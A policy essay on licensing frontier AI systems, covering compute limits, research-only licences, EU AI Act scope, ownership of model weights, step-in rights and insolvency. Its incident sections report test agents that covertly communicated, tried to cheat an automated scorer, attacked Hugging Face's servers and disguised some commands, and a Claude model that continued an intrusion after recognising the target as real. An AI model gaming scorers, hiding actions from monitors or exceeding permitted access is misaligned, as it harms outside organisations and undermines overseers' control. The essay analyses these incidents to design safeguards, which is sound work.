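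| Aguirre's caps | Better algorithms | Chips |
| Larsen and Dean's cap on a share of compute | Growth in total compute | Compute that companies could switch back to research |
| Pachocki's perplexity limit | Post-training | Better pretraining methods |
| Waiting periods | Research by people and older models | Finished models that may not yet help with research |

A limit can still be useful despite an overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and a government might never lift the limit or might lift it gradually. Unused algorithms are probably the worst kind of overhang for a licensing federation, because they can leak to makers outside it, while spare chips stay where they are.

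#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend) and better protect the weights. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident had prompted the delay.

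Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. One company's restraint did not slow the others, which is the usual argument for a common rule.

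A badly designed yearly quota could have discouraged this delay. If unused places expired on 31 December, a maker that moved a training run from November to January would lose a place for the old year and use up one for the new. It would have a strong reason to start on time, even if its security staff advised waiting. The federation could let makers carry unused places into the next year, but it would have to limit each maker to one or two. Otherwise, makers could save up places over several quiet years and build many systems at once.

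## Does a research-only licence contain a system?

A ban on sales does not stop an AI system from reaching other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, and some of these models were research prototypes with no customers. How well a research-only licence can contain a system depends partly on what "research" means, because the word covers three situations that need different conditions.

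### Three meanings of research

Researchers may study the system itself. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) gives the example of a model that researchers trained to have a hidden objective so that they could practise auditing it. In another case, OpenAI trained models similar in design to the old GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made their computations easier to follow. Such models can be small and stay in a closed laboratory. A licence for this work should limit the system's size, keep it isolated and set a date for its deletion.

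The system may also do research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaEvolve, the company's coding agent, has improved Google's data centres, chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A licence for "scientific research" might cover both, although only AlphaEvolve helps to build more capable AI. The licence would therefore have to name the subject of the research and the tools the system may use, and require separate permission for work on AI.

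Finally, "research" may mean only that the company does not sell the system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies that use unreleased systems to write code, and warns that others might use them to analyse detailed data about their customers. AI companies often run internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions start training runs. A ban on sales restricts none of this, so the licence would need to list the permitted internal uses.

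### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test in which AI agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not supposed to communicate with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to do so and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that roughly 95 per cent of the 1,200 ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as a prototype it did not intend to release.

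Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part.

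The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, it took out nothing important to the conclusions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. The disguises were small in scale, but an inspector could not rely on such transcripts alone.

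OpenAI had not applied its usual product safeguards to the test, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It had also left off the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

People had seen signs of trouble even without those monitors. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a security test and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. A licence condition requiring isolation would have added little by itself, since OpenAI already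 meant to isolate the agents.

Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the prototype's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open.

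The three models involved behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning and then continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it found that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible given the false instructions, but Opus 4.7's decision to continue is harder to explain that way.

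Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a large research programme could still cause several break-ins. A yearly limit on the number of systems would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because nearly all the agents were instances of a single model.

These incidents are weaker evidence about how a licensed regime would perform. Both companies had told their models to break into something, and a system that analyses proteins might never try to do that. No licensing body had set conditions for the tests, so we can't tell whether one would have acted on the warnings OpenAI missed. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Other companies may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them.

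### Internal use under the EU AI Act

Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that the EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. If so, the Act might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The Act supports him on prototypes under test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI's prototype seems to fit both descriptions.

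His reading is less secure once a company uses an unreleased system internally. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Pistillo argues that a maker does this when it builds a model into an internal system for its staff, and that the Act then treats the model as being on the market too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are narrower. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, internal use counts if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. Under that test, a model that runs part of a commercial chatbot service would probably count, but one that only proves theorems would not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not binding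 and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

The most important exemption for a research-only scheme is Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, which covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that followed a research-only licence exactly might qualify, and would then be exempt from the Act's duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. A federation with EU members would have to write those duties into its own licences.

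The Act does not define scientific research, though one of its recitals contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. To distinguish the two, Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. That law puts product development, such as a trial in a pilot plant, in a separate class. By analogy, studying a small model in a closed laboratory would be scientific, while making AI chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

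The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as CERN's particle collider is, and a method that a system discovers during pure research might become the basis of its maker's next product. A federation could still borrow the idea of a quantity limit by applying lighter rules to research that uses fewer than a set number of training operations.

US state laws are more explicit about internal use. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws mention it and require quarterly summaries, but do not define key terms such as "extensively".

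### Who owns what a research system finds

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Nobody can own a theorem, because patent law excludes pure mathematics and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the idea. A US appeals court also held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. OpenAI's power over the results came from having them first, since it could have kept them secret or shown them only to chosen partners.

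A patent can cover a new drug, but US courts accept only humans as inventors. If an AI system did all the inventive work, the patent might fail, and the company would have more reason to keep the discovery secret.

The US government has so far left the question open in its own programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation for the mission's intellectual property, including innovations from AI-directed experiments. It doesn't specify who should own that property, though some results are expected to become products.

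A federation would have to decide before research began whether a system's maker could share in the income from discoveries made with it. Suppose a university in one member state uses a maker's system in another state to find a new antibiotic. If the maker took a share of the patent income, it would earn most from commercially promising projects and might give them more time on the system. A ban on selling access would then have much less effect.

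The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 is a better starting point. It lets universities keep the patents on inventions from federally funded research and gives the government a free licence to use them. Under a similar rule, the university would own the antibiotic patent and the member governments could use it without paying royalties. The maker would receive a fee that did not depend on the result. The university could still license the patent to a drug company, which would otherwise have little reason to pay for clinical trials.

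### Restricting the research itself

A licence controls what people do with a system, but it doesn't stop them from inventing cheaper ways to build one. Article VIII of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would address this by restricting certain AI research. The restrictions cover research on better training methods and chips, training spread over many sites, training on consumer hardware, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. States would have to prevent research in the banned category and could not fund, teach or publish it. An international body could revise the categories as the technology changed.

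The reasoning is the same as for the nuclear secrets of 1946, since inspectors would have no data centre to find if anyone could train a frontier model on home computers. But the same research has many harmless uses. More efficient methods would let a hospital run a model on its own computers, and a ban on alternatives to machine learning could affect logicians and neuroscientists. A lecturer could not be sure that a course would still be allowed under next year's categories.

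In the United States, such a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects computer source code. The US government has restricted technical ideas before, including through hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography, according to the draft's notes. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

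The *Progressive* case also shows how hard it is to suppress an idea that several people can work out independently. A federation would probably do better to license large experiments and restrict the publication of only narrow, clearly dangerous details. It would then have to keep lowering its limits on computation as algorithms improved.

### What the licence would have to state

The licence should name the project, the premises and the people who may use the system, as a UK embryo licence names the project and the person responsible. It should also specify what AI agents may do on the users' behalf. Kwon and Casper point out that a company's staff can sometimes change a system's instructions or connect it to other systems, which outside customers usually cannot do. Fewer people should be allowed to make these changes than to use the system. Internal systems also change continuously, so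 the licence should specify which changes need new approval.

Any test with safeguards removed should run on machines with no physical route to the internet. Someone outside the testing team should confirm this before the test starts. Such a check would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection. Scientists who need published papers could use an offline copy. Monitoring should run throughout, and someone must have a duty to act on alerts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A licence could make this rule compulsory and require the company to send each alert to the licensing body as well.

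Researchers should be free to publish their findings, but not the weights, after a short review for dangerous details. If the licensing body did not object within, say, 30 days, they could publish. The maker should have no veto, since it might use one to suppress findings that embarrassed it.

**Conversion to commercial use.** US power companies ran commercial reactors under research licences for sixteen years, so a maker should need a new licence before it sells anything based on a research system. The rule would also have to cover commercial models trained on the system's answers and products containing code the system wrote. That code would be very hard to trace inside a company that also sells software, so the licensing body could require the maker to keep research code in a separate store and record everything that leaves it.

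**Storage and deletion.** The licence should fix how many copies of the weights may exist, where the maker keeps them and when it must erase them. The licensing body should be able to postpone deletion during an investigation, provided the weights stay encrypted and offline, because investigators may have to run the system again to learn why it misbehaved. Otherwise, a deletion date that fell during an inquiry would force the maker to destroy evidence. The maker should keep activity logs for longer than the weights, in storage that the system's agents cannot reach.

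## Who owns a system once it is built?

Suppose a university in the invented federation has spent two years preparing a protein study around a maker's licensed system. The licence sets a deadline for erasing the weights but doesn't require the maker to keep the system running until then, and the maker now wants to use the chips for its next system. The owner normally decides whatever the licence leaves open, so whether the university can finish its study depends on who owns the system.

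### Ownership as the right to decide what is left

Economists call this power a residual control right. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the purchase of every right over an asset except those that a contract gives to someone else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart assume that the two will agree on a price whenever the run is worthwhile, but a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets a larger share of the profit.

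The share people expect to get from a bargain affects what they do before it starts. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the chef bargains only with him and gets half, or 120. The university is in the chef's position. If it expects to bargain with the maker halfway through a study, it will prepare less thoroughly or choose a weaker system that it can run itself.

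The same reasoning applies to a licence. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny observe in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, one that does not cover everything that may happen.

Buying the maker and promising to leave its managers alone would not solve the government's problem. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot commit to intervening only in selected cases, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance. The managers would expect interference and put less effort into work whose results the government could take.

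### Five ways to divide the rights

The federation could settle ownership in at least five ways. The maker could own the system, subject to the licence. A state could own it and pay a contractor to build and run it. The federation could hold title while the maker has the right to use it. A joint company could own it, with makers and governments as shareholders. Or several parties could each hold part of an encryption key, so that none of them could run or release the system alone.

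| Right | Private ownership | State ownership | Federal title | Joint company | Split custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Maker, at approved sites | Contractor, at a state site | Maker, as custodian | The company | A custodian has the encrypted files, and each party has part of the key |
| Run | Maker, for licensed research | Contractor, on the state's orders | Maker, until its term ends | The company, for approved projects | The parties together |
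| Copy | Maker, up to a fixed number | State | Maker, with the federation's consent | The board | The parties together, for any readable copy |
| Modify | Maker, with approval for major changes | Contractor, with the state's approval | Maker, with approval for major changes | Company staff, with the board's approval | The parties together |
| Transfer | Maker, with the licensing body's consent | State, with the licensing body's consent | Federation | The board, with the licensing body's consent | The parties together |
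| Publish | Maker, once the licence allows it | State, once the federation allows it | Federation | All shareholders, by unanimous vote | The parties together |
| Delete | Maker, on the licensed date or by order | State | Federation, through the maker | The board, or the licensing body by order | Enough parties to make the key useless |
| Take the income | Maker | State, which pays the contractor a fee | Maker | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The parties, as they agreed beforehand |
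| Decide what is left open | Maker | State | Maker during its term, then the federation | The board | No party alone |

Private ownership requires the least new law, although the maker's legal rights over weights are less clear than its rights over a building. Companies protect weights mainly by keeping them secret. It is unsettled whether copyright covers them, since no human author chose the numbers. The university would probably lose its dispute under private ownership, because the maker could switch the system off.

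Under state ownership, the university would take its request to a ministry. But in a federation of six states, the state that owned the system would decide every unforeseen question about it, including those that affected the other five.

Federal title to a system resembles Euratom's ownership of nuclear fuel, and it changes less than the word "title" suggests. Hart and colleagues note that a government can own a prison and sell a company the right to operate it for a number of years, during which the company has the residual rights. The federation's title would therefore not help the university until the maker's term ended, when the federation could take the system back. A shorter term makes the title worth more.

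If a joint company owns the system, the question becomes who appoints its directors. Holmström (1999) makes a related point in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, arguing that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets, not why firms do. A single owner can answer the university in an afternoon, but a board of makers and governments may need weeks, and its members may want different things. The licensing body should not hold shares, because it would then be regulating its own property.

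Split custody creates, by design, the situation that Hart and Moore advise against. They argue that a chef should not own a yacht's galley while the skipper owns its hull, because neither part is any use without the other and anyone who needed the yacht would have to bargain with both owners. If a maker needed the consent of all six governments to use an improvement worth 240, an equal split among the seven parties would leave the maker about 34, and few makers would invest on those terms.

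Requiring more than one party's approval is useful when a decision cannot be reversed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, proposes "two keys" for such decisions, including the decision to let a system run when it acts faster than people can respond. A federation could require several parties to approve publishing a system's weights or sending them abroad, and leave everyday research to the company that built it.

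### What a private owner would do with its freedom

Hart and colleagues use residual rights to work out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into improving quality, and the contract covers neither. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, but must bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the two split its value equally. A manager employed by the government needs the government's permission to do either. The government can also replace the manager and still use part of the manager's idea.

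In a simple AI version, a maker can devise a shortcut in its safety testing that the licence does not forbid. The shortcut costs 5 to devise, saves the maker 8 and harms the public by an amount H. The maker can also develop a better monitor for the system's behaviour, which costs 3 and is worth 10 to the public.

A private owner develops both the shortcut and the monitor. It gains 3 from the shortcut (8 saved, less 5 to devise it) and 2 from the monitor (half of its value of 10, less its cost of 3). Under state ownership, a contractor who is fairly easy to replace might get only a quarter of the value of each. For the monitor that is 2.5, which is less than its cost, so the contractor does not develop it. The contractor does not devise the shortcut either, because it costs 5 and a quarter of the 8 saved is only 2, even if the state sees no harm in it.

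Total gains minus costs are 10 − H under private ownership and zero under state ownership, so private ownership is better only if H is below 10. Two variations change this result.

| Arrangement | Shortcut | Monitor | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | Yes | Yes | 10 − H |
| Private owner, with an enforced ban on the shortcut | No | Yes | 7 |
| State ownership, contractor easy to replace | No | No | 0 |
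| State ownership, contractor impossible to replace | No | Yes | 7 |

A contractor whom the state cannot replace gets half of the monitor's value, which is enough to make the monitor worth developing. A private owner who is banned from taking dangerous shortcuts does equally well. The licence therefore matters as much as who owns the system, and private ownership works best when the licensing body can foresee and detect those shortcuts.

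The limit of 10 depends on the state never paying the maker to give up the shortcut. Hart and colleagues rule out such a payment by assuming that the harm is never larger than the saving. If the harm (H) were 100, the state would pay. The maker would want at least the 8 it would have saved, and the two would split the remaining 92 equally, so the maker would receive 54. The harm would not occur, and the net gain would be 2. But the public would have paid 54 to avoid a danger that the maker had invented, and the maker would have earned far more from that danger than from the monitor.

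The general version has the same structure. Let c be the saving from effort spent on cutting costs, b the harm that this does, and β the value of effort spent on improvement. A prime mark means the extra amount from one more unit of effort, which costs 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a state manager's ideas that the state cannot use without him. Each party goes on adding effort until these conditions hold:

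| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for society as a whole | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′ ÷ 2 = 1 |
| State manager | λ(c′ − b′) ÷ 2 = 1 | λβ′ ÷ 2 = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much because his condition for cutting them leaves out b′, the harm. The state manager takes the harm into account but gets only λ/2 of any gain, which is at most half, so he does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality. In the AI example λ is one half, so the contractor gets a quarter of any gain.

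Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should collect rubbish, because poor work does little damage. They also conclude that private companies should design weapons, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it. They favour public ownership for maximum-security prisons, where guards may use force in circumstances that no contract can describe. Only 4 of the 88 private prisons in a 1995 US census were maximum security. Hart and colleagues also describe ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey and told its guards not to share information with the government officials who worked there.

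An AI maker resembles both a weapons company and a prison company. A buyer can test how well a system predicts protein structures, much as it would test a missile. But as with a prison, the conduct of staff is harder to specify, such as how carefully they should respond to a strange message in an agent's logs.

### The party that cares most

Some of what a research system produces, such as published knowledge of how to keep AI under control, benefits many people without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call this a public good. *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) argues that the party that values such a good most should own the project, even if another party makes all the investment.

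In their example, a government can spend 2 on a school improvement that is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity, which has money but cannot do the work. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that the government would keep any improvement going without its help, so it pays nothing, and the government will not spend 2 to gain 1. If the charity owns the school, neither side gets anything unless they agree, because the charity still needs the government to finish the work. They split the total value of 6 equally, so the government receives 3 for spending 2.

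A maker that knows how to build better safety tools but earns little from them is like the government in this example, and the federation is like the charity. This comparison supports public ownership of the tools and the test results, even though the maker's staff create them. It applies less well to the system itself, because an owner can prevent people from using a running system.

Besley and Ghatak also have to assume that the charity cannot hand the school back later. If it could, it would do so once the government had invested. The government would foresee this and not invest, so the school would again stay as it was. A later discussion paper with almost the same title, *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, finds that when bargaining does not go smoothly, as would usually be the case between six governments and a maker, the best owner depends on technology as well as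 on how much each party values the good.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

In Hart and Moore's model, an owner's only power is to exclude others from the asset, as a yacht's owner can keep the chef off the yacht. A federation that owned a system's weights could not exclude a maker that had kept a secret copy, and the maker would have no reason to bargain with it. But the maker would still need chips to run the copy, so the federation might get more control from owning the data centre than from owning the weights.

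The theory can cover intangible assets. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies it to AI agents that act through a person's account on an online platform. The person holds the account, but the platform may control how the agent can use it, and therefore how much the account is worth. The operator of a research system would have similar power over a university that queried the system over a network, whoever held legal title to the system.

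Know-how is harder to own. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) starts from the premise that human capital cannot be bought or sold. If the federation took over a maker's systems, the people who understood them could resign the next day. Owners normally have indirect influence over staff who need their equipment, but a skilled AI researcher can find chips at another company. This may change as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for work led by Claude suggests that some know-how is moving from staff into weights, which can be owned. Owning the weights would then be worth more.

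The most serious problem is the size of the possible harm. Hart and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a government sells its nuclear weapons to a company and signs a contract for their use. In an emergency, the company could withhold the weapons until the government paid an enormous sum, or threaten to use them against the country. A general could try the same thing, but the government could dismiss him on suspicion. Before acting against a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

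A licence can give a public authority most of that power to act early without public ownership, if the authority may suspend a maker on reasonable suspicion. The invented federation would probably do best to own the system itself, let the maker use it for short terms, allow suspension on suspicion, and require split keys for publication and export. The maker would keep enough freedom to make good research worthwhile, and the federation would not have to buy the system back when the term ended.

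### Government laboratories run by contractors

The United States has long used private operators to run government-owned facilities. Its Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the land, the buildings and most of the equipment, and the contractor employs the scientists. When the government changes contractor, most of the staff stay and work for the new one, so most of the know-how stays with the equipment.

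Replacing a contractor completely is harder. The University of California ran Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, from 1943 until 2006, when the government opened the contract to competition after a series of security and management failures. A consortium that included the university won, and the university also belonged to the consortium that took over in 2018. In the terms of the worked case, it was close to irreplaceable. Competition gives such a contractor a reason to improve its work, but a threat to dismiss it is less believable because it is so hard to replace.

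Companies do not always run government laboratories for profit. AT&T managed Sandia, another weapons laboratory, from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. AT&T had a large telephone business to support it, but a start-up that relied on building AI systems for its income could hardly work on the same terms.

State ownership did not guarantee good records either. In 2004 Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work after two disks of classified data seemed to be missing. Investigators concluded that staff had issued bar codes for the disks but never made them. The government cut the fee it paid the university that ran the laboratory by about two-thirds. An AI laboratory with hundreds of saved versions of its weights could easily make the same mistake, or the more dangerous one of failing to record a copy that does exist.

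### A power to step in that nobody has used

The Bayh-Dole Act gives the US government a free licence to use inventions from federally funded research, and a further power called march-in. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains that the agency that funded the research can order the patent's owner to license the invention to another company, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The grounds for doing so include failure to bring the invention into practical use and unmet health or safety needs.

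No agency had used this power by February 2026, according to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026). Center Forward (2024) counted eight petitions to the National Institutes of Health and two to the Department of Energy, and the agencies refused all ten. One concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came out of federally funded research at a Californian university. Patients argued that it cost several times as much in the United States as in other rich countries, and the National Institutes of Health turned them down in 2023.

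The dispute is partly about what the Act means by availability to the public "on reasonable terms", which is part of its definition of practical application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, supporters of march-in think an excessive price is not a reasonable term, while opponents reply that Congress never meant the Act to control prices. Draft guidance in December 2023 would have let agencies consider price. An owner can appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims, so a petitioner who won might still wait years for the product.

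An unused power may still affect behaviour. Stites & Harbison's *Potential Changes to Enforcement under the Bayh-Dole Act* describes significant new activity in late 2024 and 2025. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process over the university's patents, while the administration was in a much wider dispute with Harvard. A government can therefore leave a power with vague grounds unused for decades when patients ask for it, then threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute.

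A federation's step-in right should have narrower grounds and a faster procedure. It could list events that allow the licensing body to act at once, such as theft of the weights or refusal to admit an inspector, and let the maker appeal afterwards. It would also have to transfer the weights, the software, the chips and some of the staff, because a second operator would need them as well as legal permission to run the system. A company licensed to use a patent can start work as soon as it has the licence, because the patent is a public document.

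### Shares without control

Lutnick also proposed that the federal government take up to 50 per cent of the royalties from university patents that result from federal funding. Chan and Tierney (2026) explain in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* that the government would receive a share of the cash and the universities would keep the patents. Hart and Moore likewise distinguish the right to decide how an asset is used from the right to the profit from it. The two rights often go together, but a contract can transfer the right to the profit alone.

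Two American deals in 2025 separated profit from control in opposite ways. In August, the U.S. government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip company Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In June, the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The golden share brings in no profit, but U.S. Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters or send production abroad. A licensing body would have more use for control rights like these than for a share of the profits.

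In June 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a bill that would give the public a share of the leading AI companies' profits and some control over the companies. They would have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, which would hold voting shares and have equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Tom's Hardware reported that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a dividend of $1,000 a year. That dividend would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 per cent of the fund.

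Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders that week. He would not support a 50 per cent stake but favoured some public shareholding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). News outlets reported in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5 per cent stake. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, noted that Altman's earlier idea of public equity did not include the board positions that Sanders wanted. Altman's plan would also have taken shares from other AI companies, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic had agreed to it.

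Both plans faced difficulties. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that Sanders's bill was poorly received in both parties and that the Democratic senator John Fetterman called it "communist". President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership with the American public", but his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. The talks about OpenAI's 5 per cent were still very preliminary in July.

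A 5 per cent stake without a board seat would give the government no say over where OpenAI stored its weights or when it erased them. Half the board seats would give it real influence, but the directors could still deadlock, and their legal duties to the company might conflict with public safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would also have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. In a federation, the other members would have to trust an inspector from a state that lost money whenever an inspection went badly for the company.

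### Expiry, breach, sale and insolvency

A maker's right to run a system should end automatically on the day its licence expires. The maker would then have perhaps 30 days to erase every copy and prove that it had done so. The licensing body could keep one encrypted copy offline for later comparison. A maker that wanted more time would have to apply before the expiry date, so that a slow official could not extend a licence by accident.

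After a serious breach, the licensing body should seal the system's weights before hearing the arguments. Sealing means stopping every instance, encrypting the weights and giving the key to someone other than the maker. This does little permanent damage if the accusation is wrong, and the licensing body could compensate the maker for the lost time. A fine is enough for small breaches, because makers that expected to lose a system over a late report would be tempted not to report at all.

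A system can change hands when its maker sells the weights or when investors buy the maker itself. The licence should require the licensing body's consent for both. It should also apply the limit on places per maker again after a merger, because two makers with two systems each would together exceed a limit of three. Hiring can have nearly the same effect as a purchase. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, without buying the company. A federation could ask to be told when a large part of a maker's technical team leaves for the same employer.

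Insolvency is the most dangerous of these events, because the person in charge then has a duty to raise money for creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable asset left. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers. A drug company bid for the assets, including this data, but a court approved their sale for $305 million to a non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder.

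A licence may not protect the regulator either, because bankruptcy law can stop it from cancelling a bankrupt company's licence. In 1996 the American company NextWave won mobile phone licences at auction for about $4.7 billion, to be paid in instalments, and later went bankrupt. The government cancelled the licences because NextWave had not paid, but in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law forbade this. The ruling concerned unpaid debts, and US bankruptcy law leaves regulators much freer to enforce safety rules. A federation should therefore avoid selling licences on credit, and should withdraw them on safety grounds.

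If the federation owned the weights, they would not be part of a bankrupt maker's property. If the maker owned them, its licence could forbid it to use the weights as collateral for a loan and allow their sale only to another licensed maker. Either way, someone would have to pay for guards and electricity in the weeks after the maker ran out of money. Each maker could deposit enough money to cover several months of these costs when it received its licence.

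Most of these rules need legislation. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory told to halt years of work can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. A law can at least bind whoever holds the weights within the federation, even if they change hands.

### Copies without an owner

Some copies may end up with no identifiable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own server fees long after every record of its owner has disappeared. He would assign a traceable AI program to its maker, under the old legal rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. He would give an untraceable program that runs in the cloud to the first party to decrypt it and take custody, with a bounty if necessary. He wants to stop ownerless programs from avoiding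 tax and competing unfairly with programs whose owners pay it.

This is sensible for a newsletter, but it would give legal title to a stolen frontier system to whoever broke the encryption, who might be the thief's customer. A federation could keep the bounty without granting title, so that anyone who found a stray copy would be paid to report and surrender it. The original maker should keep its duty to help recover the copy, even if its licence had since expired.

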